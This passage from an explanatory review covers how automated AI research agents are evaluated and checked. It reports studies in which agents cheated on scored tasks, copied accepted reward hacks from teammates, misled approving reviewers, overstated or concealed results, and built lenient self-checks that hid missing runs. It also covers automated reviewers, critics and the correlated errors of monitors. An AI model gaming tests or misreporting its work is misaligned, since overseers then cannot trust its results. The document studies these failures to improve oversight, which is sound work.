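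Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise for only one benchmark. A prompt-injection method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden benchmark from the main study, but it closed only 2% on a third and −12% on a fourth, where it made the model worse. A team that relied only on the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

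### Marks that were too easy to clear

The agents also had to preserve the model's general abilities. The evaluator rejected a method if the 95% interval for its score on any of three ability tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the rule is lenient enough to allow a 12-point drop. The chosen methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Anthropic's announcement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. Chen and colleagues write that the check only rules out a collapse.

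In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to correct ten faults at once in a larger model. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original. On the 32-billion-weight model, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The winning version's refusal score was 1.047, and the lower end of its interval was 1.024, exactly at the limit. On the 72-billion-weight model, the winner passed by 0.001.

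This pattern can appear even if no agent aims for the limit. If refusing more requests raises a model's safety score, the highest-scoring model that passes will tend to only just pass, and measurement noise will let through some models that should have failed.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures come from the Petri audit that Sonnet was optimising for, so the trial lacked the main study's independent test.

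### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

The humans and agents worked under very unequal conditions. The human researchers described their methods in writing, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents typically had about 150 scored attempts per fault. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. The geometric mean is also a harsh measure for a single attempt, because the score falls to zero if even one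 benchmark doesn't improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

Anthropic's announcement reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best method from each group gives a much smaller difference. The announcement puts Claude's best method 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

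After the runs, another model checked the agents' transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the reviewer that approved methods (some attempts fit more than one group). One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its fault, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

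These are only the attempts the check found. Opus 4.8 tends to write down its intention to cheat, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most of them. Anthropic warns that this may not hold for future models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In both Anthropic studies, agents could read each other's results, which seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23% to 17%, though they ran each version only once. But a shared record can also spread bad methods.

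In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to satisfy the tests. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those who could see only honest work.

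Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating only from 96% to 68%. Agents who see a rejected cheat still see working code that passes the test.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting new sessions may help. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

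Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a coding problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in interpretability projects. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In a shared project on circuits, this would mean keeping a high score off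 the leaderboard until the circuit also works on sentences the agents can't see.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

An agent that has spent days raising a score is badly placed to notice that the score is misleading. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent try to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world, and they gave that judgment to a separate program.

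| Candidate | Overall score | Change in northern forests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive version | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Reject |
| Gentler version | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The aggressive version won by 0.0007, which is within the noise, but it predicted fires in the northern forests much less accurately. The average didn't show this because predictions elsewhere had improved. The outside program checked for finished results and sent a summary to a judge, which compared the regions and rejected the top-scoring version. The program could also reopen a search that the agent had declared complete.

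The judge ran on the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so the two might miss the same errors. Srinivasan and Paragiri also have only one clean example of the program overruling a misleading score, and they do not establish how often it would change the outcome.

An average over sentences could mislead in the same way. Suppose one circuit restores 90% of the logit difference whether Mary or John comes first, and another restores 99% when Mary comes first but only 83% when John does. The second has the higher average, 91%, although it does worse than the first on the half of the sentences where John comes first.

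### Setting the rules before the search

A team can prevent much of this by fixing the threshold before it compares results. Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. They chose the threshold τ for each model on separate control data, using only the circuit's size and KL divergence, and then applied it to every group of words. Differences between the circuits therefore couldn't come from adjusting the threshold to each group. The choice of threshold also needs a justification. The ability check in the Anthropic study was fixed in advance too, but it was lenient enough that large drops still passed.

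The scoring server should log every attempt, including failures and abandoned runs, so that readers can see that a result was, for example, the best of 150 and allow for luck. Chen and colleagues also had each agent describe its method and the reasons for it before training, and froze the description. An agent could still try many methods, but it couldn't change its reasons for using one after seeing the score. For experiments with random seeds, the plan should list the seeds, and the report should give the average and spread over all of them.

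Using several metrics makes it harder for an agent to get a good score by exploiting a flaw in one, provided that it has to report them all. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, treats a high faithfulness score as a possible case of reward hacking and adds three checks. Removing the circuit from the model should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the components that researchers have already identified. The last check is possible only for circuits that people have studied, and an agent may remember the answer.

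The final step is a held-out test. For the Mary-and-John circuit, a person could set aside sentences with different structures, choose the pass mark in advance, and let the server run the test once, after the agent has submitted its circuit. By Asiaee's simplest formula, a margin of ±5 points with 95% confidence requires ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 sentences. Given the prompt-injection result, it may be better to use more than one test, from different sources. If the circuit fails and the agent revises it, the old sentences become validation data, and the next attempt needs new ones.

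## Written reports that claim more than the results show

An agent can follow its plan, use a fair pass mark and record every number correctly, and still write a conclusion that the numbers don't support. Suppose it patches head 9.9 of GPT-2 in 20 sentences about giving, and the patch restores 67% of the logit difference. The agent might write in the results section that the head "strongly affects" the choice of name, and in the abstract that GPT-2 uses this head to identify people. Many readers see only the abstract, which omits the score, the number of sentences and the fact that they were all about giving.

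Agents overstate their results in a few recurring ways. They describe only the examples that worked best, or leave out the margin of error. They present a correlation as a cause, for example by writing that an attention head "uses" the recipient's name when the experiment showed only that the head attends to it. They describe a result from one task as if it held for many. They also treat a null result as proof that there is no effect.

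### Conclusions that contradict their own numbers

Several clear cases come from the 30 interpretability projects that Bai and colleagues checked. In one, an agent had to test the published explanation of the Mary-and-John task. It measured how well its circuit did the task compared with the full model:

performance retained = 100 × (circuit's average *d*) / (full model's average *d*)

Here *d* is the logit difference, as before. The result was −4.2%. If the full model's *d* is 3, the circuit's is about −0.13, which makes "Mary" slightly less probable than "John". The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised existing work, in which case it already knew the expected conclusion.

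Another agent looked for the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. It claimed that the circuit it found was important, even though removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. This doesn't prove that the circuit is unimportant, because other components may take over when it is gone, as happened with the name-copying heads in GPT-2. But the comparison with random parts was a sensible control, and the result was evidence against the agent's claim.

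A third agent studied how models handle instructions in several languages. It reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across the whole task, but that figure came from the translation subtask alone. If there were four subtasks and the neuron had no effect on the other three, the average would be about 0.03. A human reviewer noticed the mistake, but the automated reviewer did not.

In seven of the 30 projects, the conclusions lacked enough justification. The most common fault in the consistency checks was a missing test of statistical significance. Humans wrote some of the projects, so these aren't failure rates for agents alone.

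Errors like the +0.13 are easy to miss because the number is real. In *Beyond fabrication*, people labelled 256 numbers from agents' papers in physics, chemistry and related fields. They found 53 that weren't supported by the right source. Of these, 47 existed in the agent's files but described something else. Agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, one seed's score as the average of three, and the baseline's score as the new method's. One agent's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. A script that only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

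### Optimistic agents

Goodfire found its own agents "biased toward optimism" in 2025. One example was an agent that described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is meant to detect Portuguese, and half of the test texts are Portuguese. Flagging every text gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a feature with an F1 of 0.5 does worse than flagging everything. If only 1% of the texts are Portuguese, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.02, and 0.5 is a good result. Readers can't tell whether an F1 of 0.5 is good unless the agent also reports this baseline.

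Goodfire also saw agents build a write-up around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, and mistake bugs for discoveries, such as when an error produced 100% accuracy. An experienced researcher whose probe reached 100% would first check whether the answer had leaked into the input. Goodfire doesn't say how many times it saw these problems, and it expected many of them to disappear as models improved.

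Agents sometimes leave a claim in a report even after identifying a serious problem with it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, each on 100 research tasks. In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy load with a neural network. The simple model did 22.4% better, and the agent opened its abstract with this figure. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. When the agent reviewed its own paper, it called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it neither retrained the network nor changed the abstract.

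Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw and left its conclusion unchanged. In 78.1%, it overclaimed and concealed negative results. These rates are approximate, because an AI judge assigned the labels, and human experts hadn't found about 15% of the failures it flagged in a test sample. Fei and colleagues also didn't apply the same checks to papers by people, which would surely have failed some of the checks too.

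### Two unpublished questions

Most tests of research agents use tasks with a score to improve, so they can't show whether an agent can judge the value of its results. In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

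The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when such a model became less accurate on new data, and show why its approach depended on this type of model. It could access the model's internals but was free to choose its method.

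Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit, a separate GPU budget, full web access and several AI reviewers to consult. The researchers stepped in three times, to repair a fault in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask the agents to make their papers more readable.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
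|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and debugged their own GPU machines. Both graders also thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failures.

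1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They relied on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand.
2. They didn't solve problems creatively. When an experiment failed, they moved to a narrower and less interesting hypothesis.
3. They didn't start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that.
4. They used their time and money badly. Both left more than half of their API credit unspent. The personality agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
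5. They stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

To check whether Opus or OpenClaw had caused these problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found a dataset with real changes over time or place, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it also ended with a negative finding.

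### Failed tests presented as discoveries

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and none worked better than methods that ignore the internals. It then argued that no internal signal could work better. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen had tried similar signals and agreed that they don't work. The individual results may be right, but they don't support a conclusion about signals the agent never tried.

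The personality agent had a similar problem. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers, and they didn't misbehave. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original research, thought this finding could be significant but suspected that the agent's small training sets largely explained the result, since this kind of misbehaviour is hard to produce.

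Kirgis and colleagues call experiments like these underpowered. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose that removing an attention head lowers a model's score by 5 points on average, and that the drop varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a test on *n* sentences at the usual 5% significance level,

power ≈ Φ(5√*n* / 20 − 1.96)

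where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 20 sentences, the power is Φ(−0.84), or 20%, so the test would miss this real effect four times out of five. It takes about 126 sentences to raise the power to 80%.

An agent that finds no effect should report how large an effect it could have missed. With 20 sentences, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points. If the measured drop is 1 point, the agent can write that the true drop is probably below 10 points, but not that the attention head does nothing. Testing more sentences would narrow the margin, but it wouldn't provide evidence about heads the agent didn't test.

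### Caveats in place of better experiments

One of the agents' AI reviewers, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, warned them about many of the same problems that the human graders raised. It told the TabPFN agent that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". This reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient. It recommended accepting some early versions, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

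The agents answered serious criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. That is the right response when better evidence isn't available, but these agents could have designed a stronger test, since they still had most of their money and, for much of the project, several days left.

The caveats also made the papers harder to read. Africa found the personality paper so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly, but the agent had listed the unsupported conclusion among its main contributions in the introduction.

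Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Subagents, which an agent can launch for smaller jobs, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The overstatement in these papers seems to come from poor judgement rather than deceit.

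Two papers are far too few to estimate how often any of this happens. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this bias. The study's design may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a discovery, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that it had failed.

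### Whether newer models do better

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a larger test that includes newer models. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, supplied 15 ideas for follow-ups to existing papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit and could read the conditions in advance.

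None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. A paper fails this check if it breaks even one rule about honest reporting. The table gives the number of papers for each agent, out of 15.

| Agent | Passed integrity check | Paper doesn't match code | Numbers contradict records | Claims work not done | Misleading conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
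| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

The best models now report their own work much more accurately than Opus 4.8, the model in the main Kirgis experiment. Fei and colleagues found unsupported claims about equally often in all eight of their systems and thought stronger models would probably still make them, but they didn't test any of the three models that passed here. The tasks also differed, because Lee and colleagues told their agents beforehand that every number had to match a log entry. Some of Astra's success may therefore come from following a clear rule.

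GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have biased the grades. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. The pass rate depends on the judge, but both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first.

The same study used a program without a language model to trace numbers back to the agents' files. It confirmed 76% of Astra's numbers, 63% of Sol's and 14% of Opus 5.5's. The real gap is probably smaller. On average, the program recognises only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, but it must have recognised far more than a third of Astra's to confirm 76% of them. Astra may label its results in a way that the program can match.

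Better reporting hasn't yet led to better research. No paper by any agent met the scientists' standard for a successful follow-up, and only one, by Astra, was both honest and complete. To check the grading, the original scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The automated judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but with only 64% of the criticisms it could assess about scientific quality. Its grades are therefore a better guide to whether a paper achieved its goal than to how good the science was.

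Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but left one setting out of its launch script. It then built a completeness check from the same script, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs had never started. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed a shortfall but documented or accepted it instead of fixing it, much as the agents in the Kirgis experiment did.

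We may not learn much about the newest models from these 64 runs. Lee and colleagues write that the sample covers all nine agents, but they drew it from 105 runs, which only seven of the agents produced. So there is good evidence that the newest models misreport less, but little yet on whether they are better at judging what their results are worth.

### A table that limits the wording

One remedy is to make the agent fill in a table before it writes the summary. Each claim gets a row that lists the run behind it, the sample size, the uncertainty, the control and the causal test. The weakest entry limits how strongly the agent can word the claim. The agent has to delete any claim without a run. Without a control, it can't call a component important. Without a causal test, it can write that an attention head "attends to" a name, but not that the head "uses" the name. If all the data come from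 one task, the claim has to name that task.

Suppose an agent wrote this summary of an experiment on GPT-2 small:

> Five heads select the right name by identifying the recipient. They work in many kinds of sentence, and the early layers play no part.

The records behind it, invented for this example, might look like this.

| Claim | Run | Sample | Result (95% interval) | Control | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
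| Five heads choose the name | 14 | 200 sentences about giving | 71% restored (66% to 76%) | Five random heads restore 4% | Patching |
| They recognise the recipient | 15 | 200 sentences about giving | 82% of attention on the recipient (79% to 85%) | Other names get 9% | None |
| They work in many kinds of sentence | 18 | 20 sentences about telling | 38% restored (22% to 54%) | None | Patching |
| The early layers play no part | 21 | 20 sentences about giving | Score drops 2 points (−14 to 18) | None | Removing 6 of the 36 heads in layers 0 to 2 |

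The second claim has no causal test, the third has a small sample and no control, and the fourth covers a sixth of the relevant heads with a very wide margin. A summary that respects those limits would read:

> In 200 sentences about giving, patching five heads restored 71% of the logit difference (95% interval 66% to 76%), compared with 4% for five random heads. The five heads attend mostly to the recipient, but no experiment has tested whether this matters. In 20 sentences about telling, patching the same heads restored 38% (22% to 54%), but this test had no control. Removing six early heads had no clear effect on 20 sentences, though a drop of up to 18 points remains possible. The other 30 early heads are untested.

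This version is longer and less exciting, but a reader can see which experiment to run next. Each caveat is also a number or a missing test attached to one claim, unlike the hedging in the Kirgis papers.

The column for the run matters most because agents often attach a real number to the wrong experiment. A script should copy the values and the metric's name from the logs, so the agent can't take a figure from another run or mistake a standard deviation for an average. Someone other than the agent also has to enforce the limits. Fei and colleagues suggest that when an agent calls its own result uninterpretable, the system could refuse the report until either the result or the claim changes.

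A table like this would have exposed the −4.2%, the 0.73 and the +0.13. It would also have limited the TabPFN agent's conclusion to six signals, but the paper still wouldn't have been worth publishing, because the experiments were too weak. None of these studies tested whether such a table makes agents' summaries more accurate.

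## Automated checks that re-run code and read transcripts

An agent that overstates a result is unlikely to catch the mistake by rereading its own report, so many teams have a second model check its work. The problems this reviewer can find depend mainly on which records it gets and whether it can run the code.

| What the reviewer works from | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
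| The report | Conclusions that contradict the reported numbers, missing controls or margins of error | Anything the report omits or misstates |
| The code, without running it | Missing or replaced methods, a hidden 20-example limit, test data used in training | Whether the code works and produces the reported numbers |
| The code, run again | Crashes, missing files, numbers that come out differently | A wrong method that gives the reported number |
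| The transcript | Discarded runs, pass marks chosen after the results, tampering with the scoring | A weak design that the agent followed faithfully |

### What each kind of record adds

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that reads only the paper. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews, and a model acting as conference chair merges them. The merged reviews matched real acceptance decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But this measures agreement with conference decisions, and a paper that seems good enough to accept can still misdescribe its experiments.

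In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an AI reviewer judges research more accurately when it sees the code and logs as well as the paper. They looked at four faults, including data leakage (letting test data influence training) and reporting only the best of several results. For each fault, they collected 200 projects by research agents, half of which had the fault. They had inserted some of the faults themselves. With the paper alone, the reviewer was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. With the code and logs as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, catching 78% of the faults but also flagging 30% of the projects without them. The reviewer ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is long out of date. A newer model would surely do better with the code and logs, but it would still struggle to find a discarded run in a paper that doesn't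 mention one.

*Beyond the Text* compares reading code with running it. Its system, ReAgent, audited 96 projects by research agents. Researchers also checked the projects by hand and found a mismatch between report and code in 28 of them. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 by reading the code, and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. A simpler reviewer flagged all 28 but also 66 of the other 68, so its flags barely helped distinguish the two groups.

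Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects. Eight of these still had a mismatch, so a reviewer that only ran the code would have passed them. *Beyond the Text* reports that ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code.

Reviewers often can't run the experiment. The researchers started with 188 projects and dropped 92, mostly because the data or model weights weren't available. In one of the remaining projects, the file that should have held the weights was a web page. ReAgent recorded that case as "blocked", which is better than calling it a pass or a failure.

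Re-running the agent's code also repeats any mistakes in it. A stronger check is to have another agent redo the analysis independently, without copying the first. *VADE* (2026), a system that writes test questions in finance and law, used this method to find 133 defects in its reference answers. When the developers gave the same flawed answers to an inspector that could only read them, it found 57% of the defects, partly found some others, and missed 32% entirely. Many of the missed answers were internally consistent, but the evidence also supported a different answer. The comparison favours reproduction because it includes only defects that reproduction had already found.

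### MechEvalAgent and its 30 projects

The most direct test of an automated reviewer on interpretability is the February 2026 study in which Bai and colleagues checked 30 projects. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and works in Scribe notebooks. There were ten projects of each of three kinds:

- Replications, in which a research agent tested a published finding such as the Mary-and-John circuit.
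- Open-ended projects, in which a research agent got only a broad question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.
- Code and papers published by human researchers.

Separate agents carry out three groups of checks.

1. Coherence. The reviewer compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. It also checks whether the effect is large enough to matter, whether the main choices have a justification, and whether the results come with a margin of error. For the research agents' projects, it compares the plan with the person's original instructions too.
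2. Reproducibility. The reviewer checks whether each block of code runs and does what it should. A fresh agent then repeats the experiment from the plan and the code. It can't see the report, which stops it from copying the conclusions. Another agent compares the old and new results and allows a difference of 5%.
3. Generalisability. The reviewer tests whether the finding also holds for a new model and for new examples. It gets up to three tries to find a suitable case, and one success is enough, so a pass here is weak evidence.

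Each check records a pass or fail on a checklist. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. None of the 20 projects by research agents passed the item on statistical significance, while six of the ten human projects did.

Three of the paper's authors then filled in the same checklist, which took them an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's. It agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 faults the experts found, and reported another 51 that they hadn't. Most of the 51 concerned reproducibility or generalisability, which take people longest to check. The 20 it missed tended to require judgement about interpretation and scope, such as the neuron whose effect came from a single subtask.

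Bai and colleagues also tried a version that could read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45%, mostly because these versions marked too many items as failed. Some of this drop comes from the test's design, since the report-only version still had to judge whether code it couldn't see would run.

Only one expert checked each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree, which makes it hard to tell how good 80% is. The experts were also grading a system they had built. They rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but a reader can accept a confident explanation even if they would have reached a different verdict alone.

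### How many faults both sides missed

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults neither side found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, for code inspections. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that the more the inspectors' findings overlap, the fewer faults probably remain.

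estimated total = (found by experts × found by MechEvalAgent) / found by both

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults on the experts' list, or 77%, plus 51 others, for a total of 118. If it caught 77% of all faults, there were about 153 (118 / 0.77). MechEvalAgent and the experts together found 138, so by this estimate they both missed about 15.

The estimate of 153 faults assumes that a fault the experts miss is no harder than average for MechEvalAgent to find. But some faults are hard for everyone to find, and the experts and MechEvalAgent used the same checklist, so neither was looking for problems outside it. Both of these make the estimate too low. For example, if the projects contained another 40 faults that the checklist doesn't cover, the true total would be 193, but the estimate would still be 153.

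False alarms instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that if one list is complete and correct, but only 80% of the entries on the other are real, the estimate is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the true value.

Some of MechEvalAgent's 51 extra faults may not be real. Its verdict on whether code was redundant matched the experts' on only 30% to 40% of the 30 projects, so they disagreed on roughly 20. They disagreed because MechEvalAgent failed code that repeated the same block for different inputs, while the experts accepted it. If 20 of the 51 faults were of this kind, MechEvalAgent's total would fall to 98 and the estimate to 87 × 98 / 67, or about 127.

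### Three passes and correlated mistakes

Bai and colleagues ran every automated check three times and passed an item only if all three runs passed it. If a single run misses a fault 30% of the time and the runs err independently, all three miss it only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But requiring three passes also causes more false alarms. If each run wrongly fails sound work 10% of the time, again independently, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

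A long checklist makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 items and a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, a faultless project would still fail at least one item 45% of the time. Which items a project fails therefore matters more than whether it fails any.

The 2.7% is also too low, because runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. On most items, MechEvalAgent's three runs agreed for more than 90% of projects. If each run independently missed 30% of faults, all three would agree on a faulty item only 37% of the time. So either the runs are much more accurate than in this example, or they tend to make the same mistakes.

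Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

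where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 pairs, although independent judges would have done this less than once. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

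These models are old, and people often disagree about such sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result in another panel, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

The table applies Kohli's correlation to the three-run example. It assumes that the runs give identical verdicts 39% of the time and are independent otherwise.

| Rule | Fault escapes | Sound work fails |
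|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 10% |
| All of three must pass, independent errors | 2.7% | 27% |
| All of three must pass, correlation 0.39 | 13% | 20% |
| All of three must pass, identical errors | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 22% | 3% |

If all the runs make the same errors, the second and third only add cost. A majority vote is better when false alarms are the main problem. It raised agreement with the experts to 89.4% in Bai and colleagues' study, but the experts had missed real faults, so higher agreement isn't always an improvement.

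Checks can also make the same errors when they share software. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents ARATest, which turns research claims into tests that a computer can run. Automated validators supplied the reference answers for evaluating ARATest, but they read the evidence with the same program ARATest uses. A bug in that program could make both wrong in the same way. According to the paper, a passing verdict doesn't certify a claim.

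### Critics that work during the project

Goodfire has tried using critic agents both after and during experiments. One reviews the finished experiment and lists errors and limitations, but by then the computing time has already been spent. The other watches the run live through "hooks", which are scripts that the coding tool runs automatically at set moments, and steps in when the research agent tries to take a shortcut.

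Goodfire also lets researchers consult a critic from a different model family during a session. In the one example it gives, GPT-5 read the transcript of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and found an error in Claude's code. Goodfire doesn't report how often any of its critics were right, but there is some reason to prefer a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Autonomous Research Agents* finds that reviewers usually come from the same family as the agent whose work they check.

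What a critic sees and when it acts also matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a research agent sends a critic its five best questions but withholds its scores and ranking, so the critic can't simply endorse the agent's favourite. The research agent then decides which criticisms to accept, so it can ignore the most important one.

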